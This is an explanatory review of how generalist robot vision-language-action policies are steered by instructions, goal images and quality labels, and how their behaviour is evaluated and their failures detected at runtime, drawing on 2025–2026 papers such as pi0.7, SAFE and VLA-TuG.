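Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue in *DT-JEPA* that a target return describes the future too vaguely, because very different futures can have the same return. Their policy instead conditions on a compact prediction of the next steps, which it can learn from recordings without rewards. This prediction reflects what usually happened in the data, which may not be good, so they use a critic and further practice to adapt the policy to a particular goal. They report better results than earlier Decision Transformers on standard simulated tasks. Their theoretical guarantee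 compares the policy only with what the same method would learn from unlimited data, not with the best possible policy.

World-action models, which generate future observations and actions together, now run on real robots. In Apple's trials, FLUX 3 Action outperformed π0.5 on real tasks, but on RoboLab-120 the best VLA outperformed the best world-action model. These results show no consistent advantage so far from predicting future observations, though they don't isolate its effect because the models also differ in age and training data.

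## How well do instructions, goal images and quality labels steer a generalist?

A target return sets how well a policy should do a task, but it doesn't select the task. Operators of generalist models usually do that with text. Some models also accept a goal image, or labels for the speed and quality of the work. These inputs work only if the network has learned to use them, and training on many robot datasets does little to teach this.

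### Why a policy can ignore its instruction

Suppose a laboratory records a thousand episodes in a kitchen. The demonstrator fills the kettle whenever there is one on the counter, and wipes the counter whenever there is a sponge. Every recording has a correct instruction, but the first camera image already determines the task. A network that uses only the image predicts the actions just as well as one that also uses the text.

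For a policy that predicts one action at a time from the whole history, there is a limit to how much the instruction can improve the training objective:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(a_t; c \mid h_t) \;\le\; H(c \mid o_1)$$

The left side is the average gain in the log-probability of the action a_t from knowing the instruction c as well as the history h_t, summed over the T steps of an episode. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after the first image, o_1. This uncertainty is zero in the kitchen with the kettle and the sponge. When the same scene has two possible tasks, it is ln 2, or about 0.69, if they are equally common, and about 0.20 if one of them makes up 95% of the recordings.

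These limits apply to the whole episode, however long it is, so over 400 steps 0.69 comes to less than 0.002 per step. Once the arm has started to move towards the kettle, its movement reveals the task, and the instruction adds little to the later predictions. A slight improvement in predicting how the gripper closes could reduce the training loss by more than learning to use the instruction would.

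*LangForce* (2026) shows how little language can matter in a standard test. The researchers trained a VLA on recordings of a simulated humanoid working at a table, once with instructions and once with camera images alone. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a collection of simulated household jobs, the version with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the version without them 44.6%. A good score on these tasks is therefore no evidence that a model follows instructions, although the first version may still have used its instructions, since the two were separate networks.

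Robot training can also weaken the visual and language abilities that a VLA inherits from its vision-language model, according to several studies cited in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026).

### Testing with a swapped instruction

In a swap test, which keeps the scene fixed and changes only the instruction, the tester has to record what the robot does each time, because a success rate alone can hide neglect. Suppose a table holds trash and dishes, and the tester asks for the trash in half the runs and the dishes in the other half. These three invented policies all have the same success rate:

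| Policy | Clears the trash when asked for the trash | Clears the trash when asked for the dishes | Success rate | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always clears the trash | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 points |
| Picks a task at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Follows the request, but fails half the time | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50 points |

The last column is the difference between the two before the success rate:

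$$S = P(\text{trash} \mid \text{asked for trash}) - P(\text{trash} \mid \text{asked for dishes})$$

Nobody can steer the first two policies. The third needs better motor skills, but it already responds to the instruction. If the tester had used only the trash instruction, as in a benchmark with one instruction per scene, the first policy would have scored 100% and looked like the best of the three.

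Detecting neglect on this scale takes few runs. Twelve runs with each instruction give about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 50 points.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) applies this kind of test to the official versions of published VLAs. When the researchers removed the instruction, every model kept a high success rate on the simulated tasks in LIBERO. The benchmark partly explains this result, because a policy that can see which task it should do doesn't need the text. So they also gave the models different instructions in familiar scenes, and the models tended to do the task they had practised there instead of the one in the instruction.

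The objects in the scene partly explain the weaker results on unfamiliar instructions. All the models did better on the same instructions in a second set of tests with less visual distraction. The researchers conclude that objects from a practised task make the policy more likely to repeat the practised behaviour. This would be awkward in a real kitchen, where objects such as the kettle stay on the counter during other tasks.

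A policy can pass the swap test without responding correctly to the scene. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* distinguishes policies that follow the scene regardless of the instruction from policies in which the instruction retrieves a familiar movement. Policies of the second kind pass the swap test because "pick up the mug" and "pick up the bowl" produce different movements, but the arm may reach for the place where the mug stood in the recordings. Testers can catch this only by moving the mug while keeping the instruction the same. Benchmarks of this kind now include both tests, swapping the instruction and moving the objects.

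### What goes into π0.7's prompt

The developers of π0.7 tried to make the prompt more informative. Earlier models from Physical Intelligence received a short description of the task. Ai and colleagues added several other inputs, and during training they randomly left most of them out:

| Input | Content | How often training omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask | The next step in words, such as opening the fridge door | 30% of the examples that have goal images |
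| Goal images | Up to three camera views of the near future | 75% of examples |
| Speed | Length of the episode, rounded to 500 steps | About 19% |
| Quality | A score from 1 to 5, assigned by people | About 19% |
| Mistake | Whether the robot makes an error in this part of the episode | About 19% |
| Control mode | Whether commands refer to the joints or to the gripper's position | Never |

The 19% comes from two kinds of omission. Training drops all three labels together in 15% of examples, and in the rest it drops each label separately with a probability of 5%.

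One sample prompt is for peeling vegetables. It gives the current subtask as picking up the peeler and specifies 8,000 steps (160 seconds at 50 steps a second), quality 5, no mistake and joint control.

Goal images can convey details that are hard to put into words. The instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should hold the handle, but an image from the wrist camera does. In deployment, the image generator receives the current camera images, the subtask and the quality labels, and generates images of the view each camera should have when the subtask is complete. It generates new images whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds.

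Ai and colleagues add goal images to only a quarter of the training examples because the images make prediction much easier. Given images of the present and the near future, a network only has to infer the movement that connects them. If goal images were always present, the text would add very little, as in the kettle problem. The training images also have to resemble those the robot will get in deployment, so the researchers include many generated images, with the generator's errors, although most come from later in the same recording, usually a random moment up to four seconds ahead.

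Training omits different parts of the prompt, so an operator can leave parts out too. Ai and colleagues always request quality 5 and no mistake. They set the speed to the 15th percentile of episode lengths for the task, which is faster than most of the recordings but not all of them. This avoids requesting a result that no recording achieved, which is a weakness of return conditioning. Luck is still a problem, because a risky grasp that happened to hold would look fast and free of mistakes.

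### Strengthening a label

A network may respond to a label only weakly. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, exaggerates the response. At each round of turning noise into movement, the software asks the network for two predictions, one with the full prompt and one without the label, and combines them:

$$\nabla_a \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, c) + \beta\,\big[\nabla_a \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, c) - \nabla_a \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, c^{-})\big]$$

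Here a is the action chunk, h is the history, c is the full prompt and c⁻ is the prompt without the label. The gradient ∇_a log π_θ is the direction of change that makes the chunk more probable. The first term is the network's normal prediction. The bracket is the difference the label makes, and β sets how much of it to add. By Bayes' rule, the bracket points towards chunks from which the label is easier to guess.

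If the normal prediction for one joint is 0.6, the prediction without the label is 0.4 and β is 1.7, the guided value is 0.6 + 1.7 × 0.2 = 0.94. The overall effect on behaviour is roughly to replace the policy's probabilities with

$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(a) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid h, c)^{1+\beta}}{\pi_\theta(a \mid h, c^{-})^{\beta}}$$

Suppose the robot can fold a shirt quickly or slowly, and the speed label raises the probability of the quick fold from 40% to 60%. Guidance with β = 1.7 raises it further, to about 86%. Ai and colleagues use β values of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2, and apply guidance to the speed, quality and mistake labels in dexterous tasks. Much larger values could push the arm towards movements unlike any in the recordings.

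Guidance requires a prediction without the label, which the network can make because it sometimes trained without one. If the network ignores the label completely, its predictions with and without the label are the same, so the bracket is zero and changing β has no effect.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* describes two earlier methods that apply the same idea to the instruction itself. They compare the normal prediction with one made without the instruction and amplify the difference. However, if the instruction triggers a memorised reach, amplifying its whole effect would amplify that too. The paper's own method, PSG, therefore strengthens the route through the network by which the instruction helps identify the target in the image, and suppresses the route by which it acts directly on the movement. PSG does this while the network generates the action and requires no further training.

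### Do quality labels work?

Ai and colleagues tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked their recordings by speed and fold quality, then made four training sets from the best 30%, 50% and 80% and from all of them. They trained two models from scratch on each set, one with labels and one without. Performance with labels kept rising as the training set grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell, while adding the weaker recordings could make the model without labels worse.

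In a separate comparison, a version of the full model trained without the labels did worse than π0.7 on espresso, box building and both kinds of laundry. Throughput fell more than success rate, which is consistent with speed being one of the labels.

The shirt-folding experiment is fairly strong evidence that the labels affect behaviour. If the network had ignored them, the labelled model would have averaged good and bad folding just as the unlabelled one did. But Ai and colleagues always asked for the best quality in their tests. An operator who wants the robot to go slowly near a child needs to know whether asking for 4,000 steps instead of 2,000 halves the speed, and whether the robot slows down throughout or just pauses for longer between movements. A swap test would answer this by starting with the same shirt in the same position, varying the requested length, and recording how long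 each fold took.

### Instructions in unfamiliar rooms

Ai and colleagues tested language instructions in 14 scenarios, set in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Each scenario was a sequence of three to six instructions, such as tidying items away, using furniture or cleaning up a spill, and the rooms were messy enough that the robot could have done many other things. They report that π0.7 followed a significantly higher percentage of instructions than π0.5 and π0.6, with a high success rate overall. The 14 scenarios contain between 42 and 84 instructions in total, so unless the researchers repeated each scenario several times, the percentages are only accurate to within about ten points.

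They also tested unusual ways of referring to objects. All three models could put a spoon to the left or right of a fork. π0.7 was much better at requests to pick up the fruit on the largest plate, or the object someone would use to eat soup, and generated goal images improved it further. The image generator was trained on many web images and captions, so it can infer that soup is eaten with a spoon and draw the gripper holding one, leaving the policy only to match the picture.

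Goal images made little difference to π0.7's performance on short new tasks with simple instructions, such as pressing the plunger of a French press. They helped more when the instructions were hard to interpret or the robot was unfamiliar. For instance, π0.7 used generated goal images when it achieved its 80% success rate at folding shirts on the industrial robot.

### Reversing a familiar task

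In the most demanding language tests, π0.7 had to do the opposite of what its training data showed. In a reversed version of the table-clearing task, the robot had to put seven dishes and utensils into the trash and five pieces of trash into the washing bin. In a second task, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge instead of the usual reverse. The researchers had collected no recordings of food being moved in that direction.

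Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 did far better than the earlier models on both tasks, though it needed goal images to succeed on the microwave task. This is the best evidence that π0.7 uses its instructions, because a policy that chose its actions from the scene alone would do the table task exactly wrong.

The scoring makes the table task the more informative of the two. The robot gets one point for each of the 12 objects sorted as instructed, so a policy that sorts them the usual way scores zero. A policy that throws everything into the trash scores seven, so a score slightly above half is not evidence of following the instruction. In the microwave task, four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors, which the usual fridge-to-microwave routine also involves. A robot could earn all four without moving the plate, so only the two points for the plate show whether it followed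 the request.

These results also come entirely from the developer, which compared π0.7 only with its own earlier models. As Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* points out, there was no common method for checking the results independently. *When Vision Overrides Language* tests published VLAs on a shared set of instructions. Running π0.7 on the same tests would show whether its better prompt has solved the problem or only reduced it.

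### Coaching a robot through a new task

A person can also steer π0.7 by giving it one instruction at a time. Ai and colleagues tested this on loading an air fryer, emptying one, and toasting a bagel, which take up to five minutes. Earlier models did very poorly because they couldn't follow the instructions. π0.7 did much better, and improved further when it was also given goal images.

The researchers used the instructions from the coaching sessions to train the second network, which chooses subtasks, to give similar instructions without the coach. On five new tasks, the robot then did roughly as well alone as it had with a live coach. This method can correct a plan without anyone operating the arm by remote control to collect more data, but it can't improve a movement that the policy does badly, because it changes only the sequence of instructions.

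Sources disagree about how new these tasks were. On the company's website, Ai and colleagues say that after a long search they found two air fryer episodes in their own data, along with recordings of another robot arm from DROID, a public dataset. They describe these as quite different from the test. The Decoder looked at the DROID video and disagreed in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The video shows the arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to putting in a sweet potato.

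Ai and colleagues reply that generalisation consists of recombining known skills, so in practice it doesn't matter where each part came from. That is true for someone who just wants to cook a sweet potato, but the source does matter to someone whose appliance appears in no dataset, because they can't infer from the air fryer example that coaching will work for their appliance too.

As a rough guide, a robot often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks in the training data. It succeeds 60% to 80% of the time at new tasks, or at familiar tasks for which that robot has no data. An operator can't easily tell which range applies to a request, because even the developers can't always determine whether a task is new.

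### From 5% to 95% by changing the words

Several news reports say that better instructions raised π0.7's success with the air fryer from 5% to 95%. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives 5% as the success rate without instructions and 95% as the rate with human guidance. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, attributes the increase to more precise wording of the command.

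Neither the text of the π0.7 paper nor the company's post contains these figures. Exame quotes Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, as telling TechCrunch that the fault sometimes lies with the people writing the instructions, not the robot. The figures may come from the same interview, but the reports don't give the number of attempts or define success, so the figures are best treated as an anecdote about one task.

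The company's post supports the direction of the change. Given only the command "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot made some false starts and completed only part of the task. With step-by-step coaching, it did much better. Clubic similarly reports that vague versions of a request failed repeatedly, while one that spelled out each step succeeded. It cites Ashwin Balakrishna, another of the company's researchers, as saying that rewording the request improved the success rate without new data or changes to the model.

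The jump probably has more to do with dividing the task into steps than with changing a word. That is less alarming than a robot that works when asked to "load" the air fryer and fails when asked to "fill" it. It also means the person or the second network is supplying the plan, so the 95% is a result for the policy and its coach together.

Because of this sensitivity to wording, an operator can fix a failure in minutes by rewriting a sentence, whereas retraining takes days. But it also means that a success rate applies only to the wording used in the test. If a good wording succeeds 95% of the time and a poor one 5%, and users choose the good one in 60% of requests, the robot will succeed 59% of the time. Users who chose the poor wording will have no way of knowing that it caused the failure.

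One solution is to let people word their instructions however they like and have a planner translate them into phrases the policy is known to follow. Testers can then concentrate on those phrases.

### Steering from inside the network

When a robot doesn't follow an instruction, its network may have failed to encode the instruction's meaning, or may have encoded it but not used it. A probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from the network's internal activity, can help distinguish the two. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes recovered the link between the instruction and the scene with over 99% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the fault lies in the later part of the network that produces the action. This would explain why a VLA built on an excellent language model can still do the wrong task, and why a better language model might not fix this.

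A probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers run the network twice on the same scene with different instructions, then copy the internal activity at one point from the first run into the second. If the arm now does what the first instruction asked, the activity at that point carries the instruction's effect. This technique, activation patching, is a swap test inside the network. Its result can go on a simple scale:

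$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{B}}{m_{A} - m_{B}}$$

Here m measures the movement, such as how far the gripper travels left, and A and B are the two instructions. If the gripper moves 20 centimetres left under A, 0 under B and 15 after the patch, E is 0.75, so that point carries about three quarters of the effect. If the robot ignores its instruction, m_A and m_B are the same and there is no effect to trace. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies patching to the action-generating parts of π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 to see how they respond to different changes in wording.

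Researchers can also change the internal activity in order to steer the robot. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the feedforward layers, which make up a large part of every transformer. Each layer adds together a set of fixed vectors:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

The vectors v_i are the same for every input, and the input x determines the strength m_i(x) of each one. To find out what a vector represents, Häon and colleagues compared it with the vectors for the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Some were close to words about speed or direction. They grouped vectors with similar meanings, then strengthened a chosen group while the robot was running. They report that these groups causally affect which action the model selects.

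This method needs no retraining or new recordings, and it could work even where the instruction has little effect on the network, because it acts at a later stage than the text. It only works for concepts the network already represents. The same vectors may contribute to other behaviour, so pushing towards "slow" could also loosen the grip. Before relying on the method, an operator would have to measure how much the speed changes and how much the success rate falls.

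Häon and colleagues say that methods for interpreting and steering VLAs still fall far short of conventional robotics, which uses explicit models of how the arm moves. A conventional controller can be given a speed limit of 10 centimetres a second and keep the arm within it. Strengthening a group of vectors or putting a speed label in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the arm will stay within a limit.

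## Can a generalist's behaviour be predicted, and its failures caught in time?

Operators also depend on tests before deployment and alarms during it. But no tester can list every task, room and phrasing that a household robot will meet. Ten tasks with ten wordings each, in twenty rooms with fifty positions for the main object, make 100,000 combinations. At 200 seconds per trial, trying each one once would take about 231 days of nonstop testing, and a single trial wouldn't show whether the robot succeeds there 60% or 99% of the time. So testers must sample some conditions and infer from them how the robot will perform in the rest.

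### Small errors and rare failures

If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failed step ruins the job, then

$$P(\text{job succeeds}) = p^{\,n}$$

provided that the steps fail independently. At 95% per step, a ten-step job succeeds about 60% of the time. To reach 95% for the whole job, each step would have to succeed 99.5% of the time.

The formula also magnifies errors in the tester's estimate. The job succeeds 48% of the time if the true success rate per step is 93%, and 74% of the time if it is 97%. Distinguishing 93% from 97% takes more than 400 trials of each step, by the same sample-size formula used to compare two policies.

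In practice the steps are rarely independent. A robot that notices a failed grasp can try again, which makes long jobs more reliable than the formula predicts. But in behaviour cloning, small errors can compound. Suppose a policy makes a wrong move with probability ε at each of T moves. If it always recovers at once, it makes about εT wrong moves on average. If it never recovers, every move after the first mistake is also wrong, and the average is about εT²/2. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy makes 0.1 wrong moves if it always recovers and about 5 if it never does. Doubling the length of the job doubles the average with recovery and roughly quadruples it without, so short tests can make a policy look much safer than it is on long jobs.

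A run of perfect tests leaves room for rare failures. The largest failure rate q that would still produce n clean trials 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%. A robot that does 50 jobs a day would then fail every other day. (The earlier figure of 370 clean attempts for the same 1% uses a two-sided interval, which replaces the 3 with about 3.7.)

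This bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If one request in a thousand is for a task the robot always fails, there is a 74% chance that 300 randomly chosen requests won't include that task.

### Choosing the next trial

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tried to get more information from each trial. They fine-tuned π0 for three tasks on a real arm: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot before putting a block inside. They then varied the object's position among the reachable points of an 11-by-11 grid, the table's height among three levels an inch apart, and the main camera among three positions. The demonstrations covered only two opposite quarters of the table, two of the heights and two of the camera positions.

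The researchers first ran all 2,331 valid combinations, which took about 39 hours at a minute each. They scored each trial for progress, up to 6 points in the pot task. They could then use the recorded results to simulate different ways of choosing 100 trials per task and check the predictions for the rest.

The predictions come from a surrogate model, a statistical model that estimates the robot's score in any combination of conditions. One version, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions give similar scores:

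$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\!\left(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i - x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\right)$$

Here x and x′ are two sets of conditions, x_i is the value of factor i, and σ² is the overall variance of the scores. The length ℓ_i sets how far factor i can change before one result stops helping to predict another. The model learns these lengths from the trials, so a short length for camera position means small camera movements can affect the score.

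After a trial at x′, the uncertainty about the score at x falls from σ² to

$$\sigma^2 - \frac{k(x,x')^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

where σ_n² is the random variation between repeated trials. With σ² = 1 and σ_n² = 0.1, the uncertainty falls to 0.26 at a nearby point where k = 0.9, but only to 0.92 at a distant point where k = 0.3. The simplest rule runs the next trial wherever the uncertainty is greatest, so it would choose the distant point.

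The best combination in the study replaces the Gaussian process with four small neural networks and looks for conditions where each network is confident but they disagree. If two networks predict failure and two predict success, a trial will show which pair is right. If all four predict a middling score with a wide margin of uncertainty, the robot may behave inconsistently there, and another trial would do little to improve the model. The procedure starts with 30 random trials, then repeatedly fits the model, picks a trial and adds the result.

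Liao and colleagues report that their method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing to match the best accuracy random testing reached within 100 trials. At a minute per trial, this saves at most 40 minutes. The surrogate model saves much more time, because it replaces about 13 hours of exhaustive testing per task with less than two hours, whichever way the trials are chosen.

After 100 trials, the predicted averages were close to the true ones, including for the table height, camera position and quarters of the table that the demonstrations had left out. The error for individual conditions levelled off above zero with every method. The surrogate model could sample the conditions that were new to the policy like any others, so it was filling gaps in a grid. It could not have predicted the effect of lighting or wording, which the researchers kept constant.

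They also found that the effects of several changes roughly add up, which would let testers vary one factor at a time. But their results for the pot task include a large exception that such testing would have missed. On the left half of the table, the policy averaged 4.06 points with the highest table and the camera at the back. Lowering the table lowered the score by 0.63 points, and moving the camera to the right lowered it by 0.23. If these effects added up, making both changes would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points. It fell by 3.06, although the demonstrations had included both heights and both camera positions.

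Such a map also goes out of date. Fine-tuning the policy on extra demonstrations raised its average score but made it worse in a few conditions.

### Does a simulator predict real success?

Simulation makes it practical to test a policy under far more conditions, but the results are useful only if they carry over to real robots. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) tests whether they do, using virtual copies of eight real tasks. The company, which builds both robots and policies, matched the simulated arms' movements to the real ones within millimetres. It then took a policy trained only on real data and ran it both in simulation and on the real robots.

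The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.74 for success rates and 0.84 for progress scores. On the five easier tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, the correlations were 0.96 for success rates and 0.99 for progress scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that real success rises in a straight line with simulated success, though the two rates could still differ.

With only eight tasks, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95. It also comes from one policy, so it shows how well the simulator identifies the tasks that policy performs poorly on. It doesn't show whether the simulator would rank two policies correctly or predict the effect of moving a camera.

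Most of the mismatch comes from the three precision tasks. The robot put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts and none of the simulated ones. In simulation it often failed to place them at first, and the legs of the glasses could then fold up, a situation the policy had not learned to handle. A small physical inaccuracy therefore led to failure in every simulated attempt. Success rates were similar when the robot had to put a spoon in a bowl, at 80% in simulation and 100% in reality, but its behaviour was quite different, because in simulation it typically needed many tries to pick up the spoon.

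In both cases the simulator underestimated real-world performance, which is the safer kind of error. But a simulator that made contact between objects too easy would overestimate it, and a developer would find out only by running real trials.

### Which changes hurt most

Liao and colleagues summarise earlier benchmarks as showing that generalist policies are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting and background texture. In their own tests, object position mattered most, camera position slightly less and table height least. However, they moved the object by about 6 inches and the camera by about 2.5 feet, but changed the table's height by only 1 inch, so a larger height change might well have altered the order.

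The ranking also depends on what the policy saw in training. X Square Robot trained a policy for a mobile robot on simulated recordings from a green-screen booth. The policy completed 58% of its jobs there, but only 5% when the background and the table's appearance changed, even though the objects and their layout stayed the same. A policy trained in front of one background can evidently be very sensitive to backgrounds, though this may not hold for policies with more varied training.

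An average drop in success is a poor guide to the drop on any particular task. On X2Real's tabletop tasks, the average success rate of the company's best policy fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when conditions differed from those in training. Its success rate barely changed on a simple spoon task, from 82.5% to 80%, but fell from 90% to zero on putting a cup on a plate. The two tasks' success rates under familiar conditions did not predict this difference.

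Two systems with similar average scores can also fail at different tasks. GPT-6 Astra, commanding the simulated arms directly, succeeded in 36.2% of the tests under unfamiliar conditions, slightly more than the company's policy. On a 100-point progress scale, it scored 59.5 points higher than the policy at adjusting a temperature but 75 points lower at inserting a flower. It also took more than 30 seconds to make each decision, while the simulator was paused.

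Factory work adds moving parts and deadlines. In *LIBERO-Industry*, Sung, Duan and colleagues (2026) simulated loading workpieces onto conveyor belts, taking them off, and placing them in fitted slots. They tested five published policies that other developers had fine-tuned on LIBERO's household tasks. Each policy attempted 36 tasks from ten starting positions, and all 360 of its runs failed. By the 3/n rule, each policy's true success rate on this mix of tasks is probably below about 0.8%.

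One of the partial scores can mislead on its own. π0.5 ended its runs with 12.5% of the workpieces correctly in their slots, but 12.3% were already there at the start.

Sung and colleagues added industrial constraints to π0.5's tasks in stages to see where performance broke down. Success fell from 97.0% to 43.8% over the first few stages, then to 2.1% when the robot had to move several objects instead of one, and finally to zero. The need to succeed with every object explains only part of the drop to 2.1%, because the robot also did worse on each object. It transferred 18.1% of the individual objects at that stage, far below its success rate with a single object. In more than half of the episodes at that stage, the robot failed while reaching for an object. Each stage kept all the earlier constraints, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

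The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of π0.5 for a real conveyor belt, using the same 95 real demonstrations. One version also trained on the original LIBERO household simulations, and the other on conveyor simulations. At a belt speed of 3 centimetres a second, the household version placed 19 of 72 workpieces and the conveyor version placed 25, a gap that could be due to chance. At 5 centimetres a second, the household version placed 3 and the conveyor version 17. When the researchers changed the camera setup, the household version placed none, while the conveyor version still placed 34.7%. The effects of belt speed and camera setup therefore depended heavily on the training data.

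### Scores, thresholds and fallbacks

Since tests can't cover everything, developers also try to catch failures while the robot is working. A runtime failure detector calculates a score several times a second, raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, and triggers a fallback, such as stopping, backing up or calling a person. (Unlike a safety filter, a detector has to predict whether the task will fail.)

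The score can come from the policy's outputs or from its internal activity. If consecutive action chunks contradict each other, for example, the policy may not have a consistent plan. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that takes the internal activity as input and is trained on successful and failed runs of many tasks. In its experiments, runs of different tasks moved into the same region of this activity when they were going wrong, so one detector might work for tasks it wasn't trained on.

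The detector was evaluated by the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, where guessing gives 50%. Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, the version that did better on unfamiliar tasks reached 78.0% on those tasks and 81.4% on familiar ones. One detector can therefore serve many tasks, but on unfamiliar ones it ranks a successful run above a failed one in more than a fifth of comparisons.

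### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from recorded successes. The developer takes the highest score in each of n successful runs, sorts these values from smallest to largest, and chooses the one at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where α is the permitted rate of false alarms and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 successful runs and a limit of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%.

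With few calibration runs, the threshold depends on extreme scores. For 20 runs at the 5% level, the formula gives k = 20, so the highest score becomes the threshold. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports that with 20 runs, one unusual success could raise the threshold so far that the detector missed many failures. With fewer than 19 runs, no recorded score is high enough to guarantee the 5% limit.

Many detectors use a threshold that changes during the episode. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) explains that scores also drift during normal work, so a fixed threshold can be too strict at one stage and too lax at another.

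The guarantee has three limitations. It covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The 5% is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate for a particular threshold is usually between 2% and 10%. Finally, the guarantee holds only if new runs come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. If successful runs of a new task tend to score higher, a third of them might cross the threshold, and the calibration would not reveal this.

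Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured how often a standard conformal threshold keeps false alarms within a chosen limit. They repeated the calibration 14 times with different data, for limits from 10% to 50%. The threshold kept within the limit in 57–71% of the repetitions on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. They present both results as a weakness of the method. But the method guarantees only the average false-alarm rate, so individual thresholds should exceed the limit nearly half the time, which is roughly what happened on familiar tasks. The guarantee does break down on unfamiliar tasks, which are the ones people want a generalist for.

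Their own detector, VLA-TuG, uses a stricter method that limits false alarms and missed failures together:

$$P\big(\text{false-alarm rate} \le \alpha \ \text{ and } \ \text{early detection rate} \ge \beta\big) \ge 0.9$$

The early detection rate is the share of failures that trigger an alarm no later than the moment they begin. If the data don't support both the false-alarm limit and the detection target, the method returns no threshold, so a developer at least knows that the detector isn't good enough. This happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 repetitions. When the method did return a threshold, it met both targets every time on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the false-alarm limit in 40–86% of cases and the detection target in 57–90%. Each of these percentages is based on at most ten repetitions.

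A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

where π is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures that trigger an alarm and f is the false-alarm rate. Take d = 60% and f = 10%. If half of all runs fail, 86% of alarms are real. If the policy improves until only 5% of runs fail, just 24% of alarms are real, and operators may start to ignore them.

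### How many failures are caught, and how early

Podolinsky and colleagues compared VLA-TuG with several other detectors, including a version of SAFE. The figures below are early detection rates in percent, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of each run would score 20%.

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, unfamiliar tasks | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, unfamiliar tasks |
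|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long simulated tasks, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 75.5 | 34.9 |
| Long simulated tasks, GR00T N1.7 | 70.5 | 47.4 | 74.1 | 51.2 |
| Varied simulated tasks, new task | 67.9 | 40.2 | 64.6 | 40.4 |
| Varied simulated tasks, new combination of features | 67.0 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 41.2 |
| Varied simulated tasks, new skill | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| Real robot, new task | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 |

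On an unfamiliar task with a real robot, neither detector is much better than random alarms. In simulation, both are clearly useful, but on unfamiliar tasks they catch only about half of the failures, or fewer, in time. The moment of failure is an estimate, because a Gemini model labelled it from video.

An alarm at the moment a failure begins counts as early here, so these rates don't show how many seconds an operator would have to react. VLA-TuG calculates a score in 0.12 milliseconds, but in the varied simulated tasks it gets new information from the policy only every 0.4 seconds. An arm moving at 10 centimetres a second travels 4 centimetres in that time. That delay may be acceptable when the arm is about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment, but not when a glass is slipping.

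Other measures of timing can also mislead. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares a detector's average alarm time on unfamiliar tasks with the average time at which failures begin. Alarms far too early on some runs can offset late alarms on others, so a good average doesn't mean that most alarms were in time. Tan and colleagues warn that a score crossing a shared threshold doesn't by itself establish a lead time, because one detector may raise more false alarms than another.

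Tan and colleagues also measured how well detectors can tell failures from successes using only the first half of a run. On simulated tasks left out of training, their evaluator correctly ranked 82.2% of pairs of one failed and one successful run when given whole runs, and 69.3% when given the first half. SAFE scored 73.3% and 57.7%, though Tan and colleagues could not reproduce the SAFE scores in a later check. Much of a detector's apparent accuracy can therefore come from the end of a run, when the robot may already have dropped the object.

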